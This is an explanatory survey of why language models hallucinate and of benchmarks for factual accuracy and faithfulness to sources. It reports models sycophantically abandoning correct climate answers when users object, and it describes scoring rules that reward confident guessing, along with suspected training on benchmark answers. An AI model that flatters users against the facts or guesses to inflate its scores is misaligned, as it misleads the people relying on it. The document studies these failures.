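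### Is hallucination inevitable?

The theorem rules out a model that matches its training distribution closely enough to keep δ small and yet avoids errors on facts it had no way to learn. It does not prove that every language model must hallucinate. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no errors. In the example of the missing birthday, the training distribution always gives the date, so this model puts all its probability on a reply that never appears there. That makes δ equal to 1, and the lower bound on its error rate drops below zero. Kalai and colleagues also describe a more useful exception, a program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise abstains. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models.

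Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They build on a 2024 theorem by Kalai and Vempala, whose basic version weakens as the training data grow and so doesn't rule out that enough data would end hallucination. Das and Srivastava consider how much probability a model gives to statements outside its training data, which they call innovation. Under their assumptions, a model that innovates will very probably hallucinate whether or not it is calibrated, and more data alone won't prevent this.

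The result depends heavily on one of those assumptions, that all statements outside the training data are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic. A model that has never seen "4,817 + 2,306 = 7,123" can calculate the sum and so favor 7,123 over 7,124. The result therefore limits what a model can say about arbitrary facts it never saw, but does not establish what it can infer.

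Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive theory altogether and attribute false statements to the transformer, the network design behind current language models. They argue that a transformer can't withhold an answer because it must always produce a next token, and that its probabilities reflect how words occur together rather than knowledge. They accept that a model can learn to write "I don't know", but regard this as another word pattern that the model has no internal means of using appropriately.

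The SimpleQA figures are evidence against that last step. When GPT-5-mini was free to abstain, it was right on 43 per cent of the questions it answered. When told to guess, it answered a further 62 per cent of the whole set, and the small rise in right answers suggests that it got only about 9 per cent of those extra questions right. This estimate is rough because it compares two separate runs. But if the model's abstentions were unrelated to what it knew, it should have done about equally well on both groups of questions. The model may only be detecting that some questions look obscure, but its abstentions would still be useful.

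Ackermann and Emanuilov also report that an external program stopped every false answer in their tests by checking answers against a structured database and forcing the model to abstain when an answer failed. This is good evidence for such checks where a database covers the subject, but it doesn't show that other methods can't work.

A broader argument comes from the theory of computation. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can agree with a computable standard of truth on every possible input. Here, too, a model can avoid error by abstaining, if the standard accepts that. For example, a model asked to decrypt a message without the key can truthfully say that it doesn't know.

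### When the model has no doubt

Abstention helps only if the model is uncertain and the user can do without an answer. Liu and colleagues object that users of agents often can't. They imagine an agent whose internal picture of a web page omits the "Submit" button. If the agent is well calibrated, it may report that it is unsure how to finish, which avoids a false claim but still fails the task. This doesn't refute the incentive theory, which tries to explain false claims rather than failed tasks, but it does show that an agent could stop hallucinating and still not do what its users need.

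The problem is worse if the agent is sure that the button doesn't exist. Even a perfectly calibrated agent is wrong in five of every 100 cases where it is 95 per cent sure.

Models also make mistakes about facts they can state correctly. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote descriptions that fitted two similar scientists, added a fact that ruled one of them out, and asked which scientist was meant. One illustration describes a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" and offers a choice between Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein. A model may still pick Einstein because so much of its training text connects him with relativity. Across 2,925 questions, eight model set-ups gave the wrong name 2.5 to 37.2 per cent of the time. Models made many of these errors even though they answered separate questions about the relevant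 facts correctly.

A second set of 500 questions tested everyday choices. They resemble a puzzle in which someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. Google's Gemini chose wrongly on 3.6 per cent of the questions, OpenAI's GPT on 8.8, Anthropic's Claude on 16.2 and DeepSeek on 36.4. The researchers designed the questions to mislead models, so these rates don't show how often the models err in ordinary use.

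They explain both results by frequency. In their theoretical model, the odds of the tempting answer against the right one depend on how often each association appeared in the training text. The proof assumes that once the prompt has made both answers candidates, the rest of its wording doesn't change their relative odds. That comes close to assuming the conclusion, and they accept that the assumption holds only when the language model hasn't learned how the two cues relate. The experiments are stronger evidence than the proof because they show directly that a language model can have the facts and fail to use them.

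Kalai and colleagues' account allows for such failures, which they class under "poor models". When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The difficulty came from how models read text rather than from a missing fact. They read it as tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which hide the individual letters. The related model DeepSeek-R1 got the answer by first spelling the word out. Kalai and colleagues suspect that a similar weakness causes invented references. Most publications appear several times in the training text, so errors should be rare under the argument about one-off facts, yet references have been a prominent source of hallucination.

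### Giving way to the user

A model can also give a true answer and then abandon it to agree with the user. This is an example of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Developers often use people's ratings of answers in post-training, and if raters prefer answers that agree with them, the training rewards agreement along with accuracy.

UNESCO and University College London measured the effect in *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report they presented at the COP31 climate conference on 16 November 2026. The report covered up to 33 models and 13 languages, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). Without pressure, the models answered 90 per cent of neutral questions correctly, according to Kitson's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026).

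In a separate experiment, the researchers repeatedly disputed correct answers from 15 models. The Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points and that every model eventually adopted a false position. When a model gave way, it did so at the first objection about 80 per cent of the time. As Bot Mutiny's *Chatbots can change correct climate answers when challenged* (2026) notes, this doesn't mean that every model changed every answer.

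The models had just given the right answers, so missing knowledge can't explain these errors. A test of single questions wouldn't detect them. In the desk example, a chatbot that had correctly told the customer she had 14 days to return the desk might change its answer to 30 if she insisted.

Never changing a disputed answer would be a poor remedy, because users are sometimes right. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time, and users dispute 80 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, they dispute 8 wrong ones and 9 right ones, so an objection is a good reason to check the answer again, but not to accept whatever the user proposes. The climate experiment included objections only to correct answers, so giving way was always a mistake there. In ordinary use, it would sometimes correct an error.

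The same report gives some evidence that models err more where training text is scarce. According to InternetUA, accuracy was above 88 per cent in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, but 81.4 per cent in Urdu and 78.3 per cent in Swahili, which have less text online. Another possible explanation is that the models understand questions in those languages less well.

### Why models depart from a source

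A model can misreport a document in its context even though the fact is there to read, so gaps in the training data can't explain these errors. One cause is that what the model learned in training can outweigh what the document says. Suppose 30-day refund periods appear twenty times as often in the training text as 14-day ones. Before the model reads the shop's returns page, the odds are 20 to 1 in favour of 30. If the page gives 14, and this shifts the odds by a factor of 100, they become 5 to 1 in favour of 14, and the model will still answer 30 about one time in six. A plain sentence should shift the odds much further, but a figure in a badly formatted table may shift them less.

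The question about Fermi and Einstein shows the same competition. The description ruled Einstein out, so a model that chose him was unfaithful to the text as well as wrong. Liu and colleagues note that even a perfect search tool would not solve this problem, because a model can find the right document and still misread it or fail to resolve a conflict between the document and its memory.

Knowledge a model learned in training sometimes improves its answer, as when a document misprints the year a vaccine was approved and the model gives the correct one. Training the model to follow its documents more strictly would prevent some of these accidental corrections, along with the errors that learned knowledge causes.

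Long inputs can also lead to false statements, because a relevant passage may have less influence on the answer. Transformers use a mechanism called attention, which gives each token in the context a weight and blends information from the tokens in proportion. The weights add up to one, so weight given to other tokens leaves less for the relevant passage. If a 20-token sentence states the refund period, and each of its tokens gets 50 times the weight of an ordinary token, the sentence receives about half of the total weight in a context of 1,000 tokens, but only about 1 per cent in a context of 100,000. Real models run many attention operations side by side and learn to concentrate some of them on a few tokens, so the sentence usually loses much less weight than this. But a long context is also more likely to contain conflicting passages, such as last year's returns policy. And if the sentence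 stating the 14-day period has little influence on the answer, the model may give the 30-day period it learned in training.

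## How is factual accuracy measured?

The simplest way to measure factual accuracy is to ask a model questions that each have one known answer, such as a person's birthday, and count how many it gets right. This doesn't work for longer answers such as biographies, which can be worded correctly in many ways and can contain both true and false claims. To grade these, evaluators split each answer into claims and check each one. With either method, they also have to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which can change which model ranks first.

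### Short questions

The best-known short-answer test is OpenAI's SimpleQA, the set on which GPT-5-mini abstained so often. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI built it. Human annotators wrote questions with a single answer that would not change over time. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" would not qualify, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm are both right, so the annotator has to ask for the city or the company. A second annotator then answered each question without seeing the first one's answer, and the researchers dropped the question if the two disagreed. To make sure the questions were hard, annotators saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong.

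In SimpleQA, a language model grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted by comparing it with the reference answer. One question is which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the reference answer is Wout Weghorst. The grader marks a reply incorrect if it names him but adds, with some doubt, that Virgil van Dijk also scored, because a false claim counts as an error even when hedged. The incorrect category therefore includes some hedged errors that narrower definitions of hallucination exclude.

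The main score is an F-score, the harmonic mean of the percentage of all questions the model answered correctly and the percentage of attempted questions it answered correctly. In 2024, GPT-4o answered 38.2 per cent of all questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9 per cent. Their F-scores were much closer, at 38.4 and 35.0, because Claude declined to answer 35 per cent of the questions and GPT-4o declined 1 per cent.

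Haas, Yona and colleagues point out in *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) that the original set was repetitive, with 119 questions about the founding of Colombian municipalities. They cut the 4,326 questions to 1,000 by removing near-duplicates, questions that relied on websites that restrict AI crawlers, and questions whose sources conflicted. They also balanced the topics and discarded questions that three leading models all answered correctly. In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 55.3 per cent of the new set right and GPT-5 got 50.9 per cent. By December, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 72.1 per cent, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025). That figure is a year old, and the best current models probably do better.

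All these models answered from memory. Haas and colleagues report that models with a search tool score nearly perfectly, so the test measures what a model has stored in its weights, not how accurate a chatbot with web access will be.

How often a model declines to answer also affects its score. Claude Opus 4 got 19.2 per cent of SimpleQA Verified right, far below GPT-5, but it attempted only about a third of the questions. On those it was right 54.1 per cent of the time, against 53.8 per cent for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* explains that the research group, which runs the test itself, decided in August 2026 to remove this difference. It now tells models that they are playing a guessing game with no penalty for errors. Before the change, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82 per cent of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2 per cent. Among the models Epoch AI retested, the average share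 of questions declined fell from 15 per cent to under 1 per cent. The new scores are a fairer comparison of knowledge, but they no longer show whether a model would admit ignorance to a user who hadn't asked it to guess.

### Long answers, claim by claim

Wei and colleagues left open whether a model that does well on short questions is also accurate when it writes several paragraphs full of facts. The usual way to find out has five steps:

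1. Split the answer into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, with names in place of words such as "she" or "there".
3. Look for evidence, either in a fixed source such as Wikipedia or on the web.
4. Decide whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
5. Combine the verdicts into a score.

Suppose a model writes this about an invented botanist: "Ada Brennock was a Scottish botanist, born in Perth in 1902. She taught at Glasgow and described three new mosses. She won the Harwell Medal in 1951." The evaluator finds an obituary and a list of university staff.

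| Claim, rewritten to stand alone | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ada Brennock was Scottish. | The obituary agrees. | Supported |
| Ada Brennock was a botanist. | The obituary agrees. | Supported |
| Ada Brennock was born in Perth, Scotland. | The obituary agrees. | Supported |
| Ada Brennock was born in 1902. | The obituary gives 1904. | Contradicted |
| Ada Brennock taught at the University of Glasgow. | The staff list includes her. | Supported |
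| Ada Brennock described three new mosses. | The obituary names all three. | Supported |
| Ada Brennock won the Harwell Medal. | None | Undecided |
| Ada Brennock won the Harwell Medal in 1951. | None | Undecided |

The evidence supports five of the eight claims, which gives a precision of 62.5 per cent. If the evaluator leaves out the two undecided claims, precision rises to 83 per cent. Neither choice is obviously right, since the model may have invented the medal or the obituary may have omitted it. Rewriting the claims can also introduce mistakes. The biography doesn't specify which Perth, and an evaluator who filled in the Australian city would have marked a true claim as false.

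According to the online survey *What is Factuality & Hallucination Detection?*, FActScore introduced this approach in 2023, and its automated scores had an error of less than 2 per cent compared with human judgement. A score can be that close even if many individual verdicts are wrong, because wrongly accepted claims offset wrongly rejected ones. In 2024 SAFE used a language model with a search engine to check the claims. It cost about a twentieth as much as human annotators and was right in 76 per cent of the cases where it disagreed with them. The annotators were crowdworkers rather than experts, and the comparison can't reveal mistakes that they and SAFE both made.

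Precision has an obvious flaw as a target. A model that writes only "Ada Brennock was a botanist" scores 100 per cent. The paper that introduced SAFE therefore adds a measure of recall. The evaluator chooses a number K of facts that a reader would want. If an answer has N claims and S of them are supported, then:

- precision P = S/N
- recall R = S/K, or 1 if S is greater than K
- combined score = 2PR/(P + R)

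With K set at 10, the full biography has a precision of 0.625 and a recall of 0.5, so it scores 56 per cent. The single sentence has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so it scores 18 per cent. SAFE leaves out claims that are irrelevant to the question, so a model can't raise its score with general remarks about Perth. But every relevant, supported claim counts equally towards S, so a model could reach ten supported claims with minor details of Brennock's life and never mention the mosses. To prevent that, the evaluator has to list in advance the facts that a good answer must contain, which takes more work because each question needs its own list.

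### The FACTS Benchmark Suite

Google DeepMind's FACTS Benchmark Suite, launched with Kaggle in December 2025, uses both kinds of test. Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, runs the models and publishes the standings. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the suite's four parts.

FACTS Parametric asks models to answer 2,104 short questions from memory, such as who played harmonica on the theme of *The Rockford Files*. The researchers began with questions that reflected the interests of many users, picked the least common topics, and kept only questions that five open-weight models all got wrong. Three annotators checked each answer, which also had to appear in Wikipedia. Gemini 2.5 Pro grades every response three times, and the score is the average.

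FACTS Search has 1,884 questions, most of which take several steps to answer. One asks for the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers, whom the model must first identify. Every model uses the same search engine, so a developer can't gain an advantage by supplying a better one. Gemini 2.0 Flash grades the answers.

FACTS Multimodal has 1,522 questions about images. For each question, annotators listed the essential facts and some optional ones. An answer passes only if it covers the essential facts and does not contradict the list, the image or common knowledge. One model's description of a mural of the alphabet covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's signature was in white inside the mural, when the name appears in black below it.

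FACTS Grounding measures faithfulness rather than factuality. The model is given a request and a document of up to 32,000 tokens, and is told to answer using only the document. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 each judge whether the document supports every claim in the answer. They also reject answers that avoid the question. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell could reply that the company "faced challenges". Almost any financial report would support that claim, but it doesn't tell the reader why revenue fell.

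The overall FACTS score is the average of the four accuracy figures. Gemini 3 Pro led at launch with 68.8 per cent, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 62.1 and GPT-5 at 61.8. The March 2026 figures below come from The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), a newsletter that follows Kaggle's standings.

| Part | Gemini 3 Pro, December 2025 | Leader, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric | 76.4% | 78.9% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
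| Search | 83.8% | 85.6% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |
| Multimodal | 46.1% | 46.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Grounding | 69.0% | 76.2% (GPT-5.2) |
| Average | 68.8% | 67.7% (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) |

The leading average was lower in March than at the launch, although Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored higher than its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, on Parametric and Search. Its average of 67.7 implies that its other two scores average about 53 per cent, compared with almost 58 for Gemini 3 Pro. A developer choosing a model to summarise contracts would do better to use the Grounding score than the average, because a model can gain knowledge while becoming less faithful to documents.

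### What should an error cost?

On FACTS Search, Gemini 3 Pro got 83.8 per cent of the questions right and 11.8 per cent wrong, and declined the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 got 73.2 per cent right and 9.9 per cent wrong. Gemini's accuracy is more than ten points higher, even though Claude made fewer false claims, because refusals and errors lower accuracy equally.

An evaluator can separate the two by giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −L for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability c of being right, its expected score for answering is:

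c − (1 − c)L

This is above zero, and so better than abstaining, only if c is greater than L/(1 + L). Suppose the evaluator wants answers only when the model's confidence exceeds some threshold t. Setting L/(1 + L) equal to t and solving for L gives:

L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues prints 2 for the middle case, but the formula and the *Nature* version give 3.) Applying these penalties to the FACTS Search results gives the following scores per 100 questions:

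| Threshold t | Penalty L | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 83.8 | 73.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 72.0 | 63.3 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 48.4 | 43.5 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −22.4 | −15.9 |

Claude overtakes Gemini at a threshold of about 0.85. The calculation is a little unfair to both, because neither model was told about the penalties and each might have declined more questions if it had been.

For this reason, Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. Without it, a model that usually guesses and one that often abstains may each be suitable for a different purpose. They tested this on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more often as the penalty for wrong answers rose, but not often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, which is worse than answering "I don't know" to every question.

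The F-score can reward guessing even when the guess is probably wrong. If a model attempts a share a of the questions and gets a share c of the whole set right, its F-score is 2c/(1 + a). One more guess raises the score on average if its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + a), half the current F-score. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score on SimpleQA Verified was 55.6, so it would have gained on average from any guess with more than a 28 per cent chance of being right. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the F-score could reward guessing and suggested a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead. At a penalty of 9, none of the models they tested in 2024 would have scored above zero.

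Penalties can only improve a model's choices if it has some idea of when it is likely to be wrong. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it. The researchers got a better guide to accuracy by asking each question 100 times. The more often a model gave its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be right. For o1-preview, the frequency of the most common answer roughly matched its accuracy.

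The right threshold depends on the consequences of an error, so no calculation can determine it. Kalai and colleagues contrast a made-up expansion of an acronym with a wrong figure for a lift's weight limit. A penalty of 1 may be enough for the acronym error, but even 9 seems low for the weight limit error.

### Where the scores mislead

Some reference answers are wrong. Wei and colleagues had a third annotator answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and the grader marked 56 of the answers incorrect. Of these, 15 were the grader's mistakes and 13 were the annotator's. The other 28 were due to faults in the questions or reference answers, which suggests that about 3 per cent of the set is defective. For example, reputable sources disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve.

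Haas and colleagues later found a higher share. They removed 145 (12 per cent) of the 1,218 questions left after their earlier filters, because the sources conflicted or the question was ambiguous. They applied different criteria, but the share was probably also higher because their earlier filters favoured questions that three leading models had all got wrong. When a reference answer is false, correct answers are marked wrong, so selecting for hard questions also selects for faulty ones.

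Graders make mistakes even when the reference is right. One SimpleQA question asks how many UN Volunteers served in 2019. The reference is 8,282, and the original grader rejected an answer of 8,333, which is within 1 per cent of it. Haas and colleagues gave numerical references an acceptable range, in this case 8,199 to 8,365. On the same 1,073 questions, that change alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5 to 58.4. The gain is larger than the gap between GPT-5 and o3 on the finished test, so small differences in a ranking may come from the grading.

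Long answers are harder to grade. Cheng and colleagues compared the FACTS Grounding judges with human raters, who had accepted 252 answers and rejected 68. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash caught only 33 of the bad answers and wrongly rejected 42 sound ones, while GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly rejected 69. If those error rates held for other models' answers, a perfectly faithful model would score only about 78 per cent, not far above GPT-5.2's 76.2. The judges' errors may therefore account for more of GPT-5.2's shortfall from 100 per cent than its own errors do.

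Google's models also grade most of the FACTS tests on which they lead, and language models tend to favour their own output. Cheng and colleagues checked for this bias on the Parametric test by grading with a panel of Gemini, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 4, and got the same ranking. This is reassuring for short answers, where the grader only has to match a name or number, but it is weaker evidence for long answers, which require more judgement.

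Once a test is public, its questions can end up in training data. A model may then have learned the answers without knowing more about anything else. Epoch AI suspects that this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct on SimpleQA Verified. FACTS keeps part of each test private for this reason. A model with a search tool can also find a web page that lists the questions with their answers.

Tests also leave out facts that change. SimpleQA's annotators had to write questions whose answers would stay the same, and FACTS Search excludes answers that are likely to change within five years. This saves evaluators from having to keep updating the reference answers, but it means the tests miss the kind of error most chatbots made about Arizona's signature deadline. A model could therefore score perfectly on both tests and still give voters outdated rules.

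Even a flawless test of this kind would not show how often a model gives wrong answers in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that models get wrong. On FACTS Parametric, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 22 per cent of the questions incorrectly. If one in twenty of a user's questions were that hard, and the model erred on 1 per cent of the others, it would be wrong about 2 per cent of the time. If half of the questions were that hard, it would be wrong nearly 12 per cent of the time. To measure the actual rate, a developer would have to check each claim the model made in a random sample of real conversations.

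## How is faithfulness to a source measured?

An evaluator needs only a claim and its source to judge whether the claim is faithful. The source can entail the claim, contradict it or do neither. It entails the claim if anyone who accepts the source must also accept the claim. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts the test in everyday terms by calling a claim faithful if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document.

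### One notice, three verdicts

Suppose a road authority publishes this notice: "High winds closed the Severn Bridge at 9am on Friday. Two of its four lanes reopened at 4pm. The other two stayed shut until Saturday." A model summarises it as: "High winds closed the Severn Bridge, which opened in 1966, for seven hours on Friday. All four lanes reopened that afternoon."

| Claim | Relevant part of the notice | Verdict |
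|---|---|---|
| High winds closed the bridge on Friday. | First sentence | Entailed |
| The bridge was completely closed for seven hours. | 9am to 4pm | Entailed |
| The bridge opened in 1966. | None | Left open |
| All four lanes reopened on Friday afternoon. | Two stayed shut until Saturday. | Contradicted |

The bridge did open in 1966, so a factuality check would accept the third claim. Si and colleagues would still count it as hallucinated, because it can't be verified from the document. A checker with only the notice can't tell whether an added date is true or invented, so it would give the same verdict if the model had written 1976.

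Counting the words a claim shares with its source would be a poor test of faithfulness. The words "seven hours" don't appear in the notice, although the claim follows from it, while the false claim about the lanes uses words from the notice. Researchers have tried several better tests.

### Annotators, entailment models and questions

The most direct method is to have people compare a model's output with the source and mark whatever the source doesn't support, as Maynez and colleagues did with their news summaries. Developers of automatic checkers still use human labels as the standard to match. But annotation is expensive, and annotators often disagree. Si and colleagues cite an audit of two popular collections of labelled claims, which found 9.1 per cent of the examples ambiguous and 6.6 per cent mislabelled, so even a flawless checker would have scored lower because of them.

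Entailment models automate the three verdicts. They are networks trained on natural language inference, a task in which each example is a pair of sentences labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The model reads a source sentence s and a claim c and gives a probability for each label. One simple way to score a summary with n claims is to compare each claim with every source sentence, keep the best match and average the results:

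score = (1/n) Σ_c max_s P(s entails c)

This works for the first claim about the bridge, which a single sentence supports. It fails for the claim about the seven hours, because the closing time is in one sentence and the reopening time is in the next, so neither sentence alone entails the claim. Giving the model the whole document can solve this, but a model trained on pairs of short sentences may handle long documents badly. Si and colleagues add that such models struggle with the variety of errors language models make.

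In a question-based check, a program writes questions that the summary answers, answers each one from the summary and again from the source, and compares the two answers. For "When did the bridge open?", the summary gives "1966" and the notice gives no answer, so the claim is unsupported. For "How many lanes reopened on Friday?", the summary gives "four" and the notice gives "two", which shows that they contradict each other on the number of lanes. However, the result depends on which questions the program asks. If it asks only "When did lanes reopen?", the answers are "Friday afternoon" and "4pm on Friday", which agree, so the check misses the false claim about the number of lanes.

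### FaithLens and other trained checkers

Newer checkers are trained on whole documents paired with claims. AlignScore, which has 355 million parameters, was trained on 4.7 million examples. MiniCheck has 7 billion parameters but was trained on only 35,000 examples, which a larger model helped to write. Most such checkers give only a verdict, so users have to work out for themselves why a claim is unfaithful.

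FaithLens gives an explanation along with its verdict. Si and colleagues built it from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights. They took public labeled examples and used DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a much larger model, to write reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for each. They dropped every example whose verdict disagreed with the label or whose explanation did not make the small model more confident of the right label. To keep the data varied, they also kept only examples that helped the small model with at least half of a diverse set of test cases. This filtering cut the training set from 52,000 examples to 28,000.

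After fine-tuning FaithLens on the result, the researchers used reinforcement learning. The model earned one point for a correct verdict, one for the right format, and one if its explanation led an untrained copy of Llama to the correct verdict. The last reward measures the explanation's quality only indirectly, since one that just stated the answer confidently enough might earn it too. Some reassurance comes from human judges, who compared 120 of the explanations with GPT-4o's and found FaithLens's more informative in 47 per cent of cases and less informative in 12 per cent.

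Si and colleagues report accuracy as macro-F1. This calculates an F-score separately for faithful and hallucinated claims and averages the two, so that a checker can't do well by ignoring the rarer kind. If 90 of 100 claims are faithful, a checker that accepts everything is right 90 per cent of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 47. Over 12 sets of claims, drawn from summaries, dialogues and answers based on documents, the averages were:

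| Checker | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before training | 56.3 |
| MiniCheck | 80.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 |
| FaithLens | 86.4 |

FaithLens's score fell to 81.2 without the data filtering and to 82.6 without the reinforcement learning. Its average is only slightly higher than GPT-5.2's. GPT-5.2 did better on seven of the 12 sets and FaithLens on four, and FaithLens's lead comes mainly from much higher scores on one set of meeting summaries and one of news summaries. But checking about 1,200 claims cost $0.10 with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2, so a company could afford to use FaithLens to check every answer it sends out. FaithLens does not separate contradicted claims from unsupported ones, so it would give the bridge's opening year and the four lanes the same verdict.

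The alternative is to ask a large general model for a verdict, as the FACTS Grounding test does with two judges. Such a judge needs no special training and can combine facts from across a long document. An evaluator can also change the standard by rewriting a sentence of the instructions. This is convenient, but it means that small changes in wording can change the result, as GPT-5.4's shifting verdicts showed in the test by Valjakka and colleagues.

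### The Vectara leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells software for answering questions from documents, runs one of the best-known rankings of models by faithfulness. Each model has to summarise articles in at most a fifth of their length, without inferring anything or adding knowledge of its own. Vectara's trained checker, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5. Vectara leaves refusals out of this rate but publishes how often each model refuses, because a model can lower its rate by refusing hard articles.

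The original test, which used 1,000 articles, had become almost too easy for the best models. In August 2025, the lowest hallucination rates on Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* ranged from 0.6 to 1.1 per cent, a difference of about five summaries. In late 2025 Vectara moved to a new set of more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. It classes about half of them as complex, including an extract from a technical manual on how the electrical state of a chip's pins determines how the chip starts up.

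Rates rose sharply. At the launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate, 3.3 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 had rates above 10 per cent, and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had just released, had a rate of 13.6 per cent. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the scores are more useful for understanding the test than for choosing a model today.

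A larger set of articles makes a rate more precise but gives no reason for it to rise. The length and difficulty of the articles do, and Vectara found higher rates for both long and complex ones. Part of the effect is simple arithmetic, because one bad claim can fail a whole summary and longer articles allow longer summaries. If a model gets each claim wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error in n claims is:

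1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If the chance of an error in each claim, e, is 0.2 per cent, a summary of five claims contains an error 1 per cent of the time and a summary of 50 claims 9.5 per cent of the time. The share of summaries with an error would therefore rise almost tenfold even though the model's error rate per claim stayed the same. Vectara also changed the prompt, so the difference between the old and new rates can't be read as a decline in the models.

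The checker's mistakes distort results most when few summaries are unfaithful. Suppose a checker catches 80 per cent of unfaithful summaries and wrongly flags 3 per cent of faithful ones. A model with a true rate of 2 per cent would get a published rate of 4.5 per cent, and a model with a true rate of 10 per cent would get 10.7. The second model makes five times as many errors, but its published rate would be only a little over twice as high. Vectara sells HHEM, so it has a reason to make the checker good but also an interest in showing that models need checking.

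### Do factual models rank as faithful ones?

GPT-5 had a rate above 10 per cent on Vectara's test, yet it received a perfect score for faithfulness in HKU Business School's *A New In-Depth Report of AI Large Language Models*. The University of Hong Kong's business school scored 37 models out of 100 for avoiding factual hallucinations and again for avoiding what it calls faithful ones. Some models did far better on one than on the other:

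| Model | Factual score | Faithful score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Thinking) | 72 | 100 |
| Claude 4 Opus (Thinking) | 73 | 92 |
| Grok 4 | 71 | 80 |
| o3 | 49 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 44 | 96 |

Across all 37 models, the published scores for faithfulness and facts have a correlation of about 0.63, so a model that did well on one test usually did fairly well on the other. There were exceptions. OpenAI's o3 shared first place for faithfulness but was joint 14th on facts, while Grok 4 came third on facts and joint 13th for faithfulness.

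The comparison has several limits. The models date from 2025, with GPT-5, released that August, among the newest. HKU Business School's faithfulness score also covers whether a model follows instructions, so a formatting error or an omitted requirement can lower it even if every claim agrees with the source. All 37 faithfulness scores are multiples of four, which would fit a test of 25 items. If so, o3 and o4-mini differ by a single item. The school concludes that models control unfaithful output better than factual errors, but the two tests may not be equally hard. A model that scored 100 here made many errors on Vectara's longer documents.

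### One invented clause in a legal report

Summaries are a convenient test because the source is a single text, but an agent may have to find the relevant facts in a folder of files and produce a finished document from them. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, built its Legal Agent Benchmark around such jobs. Each task supplies a closed set of client papers, such as contracts and emails, and experts have written the criteria that the finished work must meet.

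Grading against a list of criteria is good at catching omissions but can miss false additions. Suppose a client is buying a company and wants to know which of the company's contracts the other party can end if the owner changes. An agent correctly reports all six that allow this but adds a seventh that doesn't. If no criterion mentions the seventh contract, the report passes, and the client may waste weeks negotiating a consent it doesn't need.

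Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* closes this gap. The firm runs agents on 120 private tasks from 24 areas of legal practice, and a panel of three judges grades each document criterion by criterion. Version 1.1, which the firm developed with Harvey, also checks each document against its sources. A document that meets every criterion but contains a material hallucination gets no credit. Harvey's studies with legal professionals had found that hallucinations strongly affect which work lawyers prefer.

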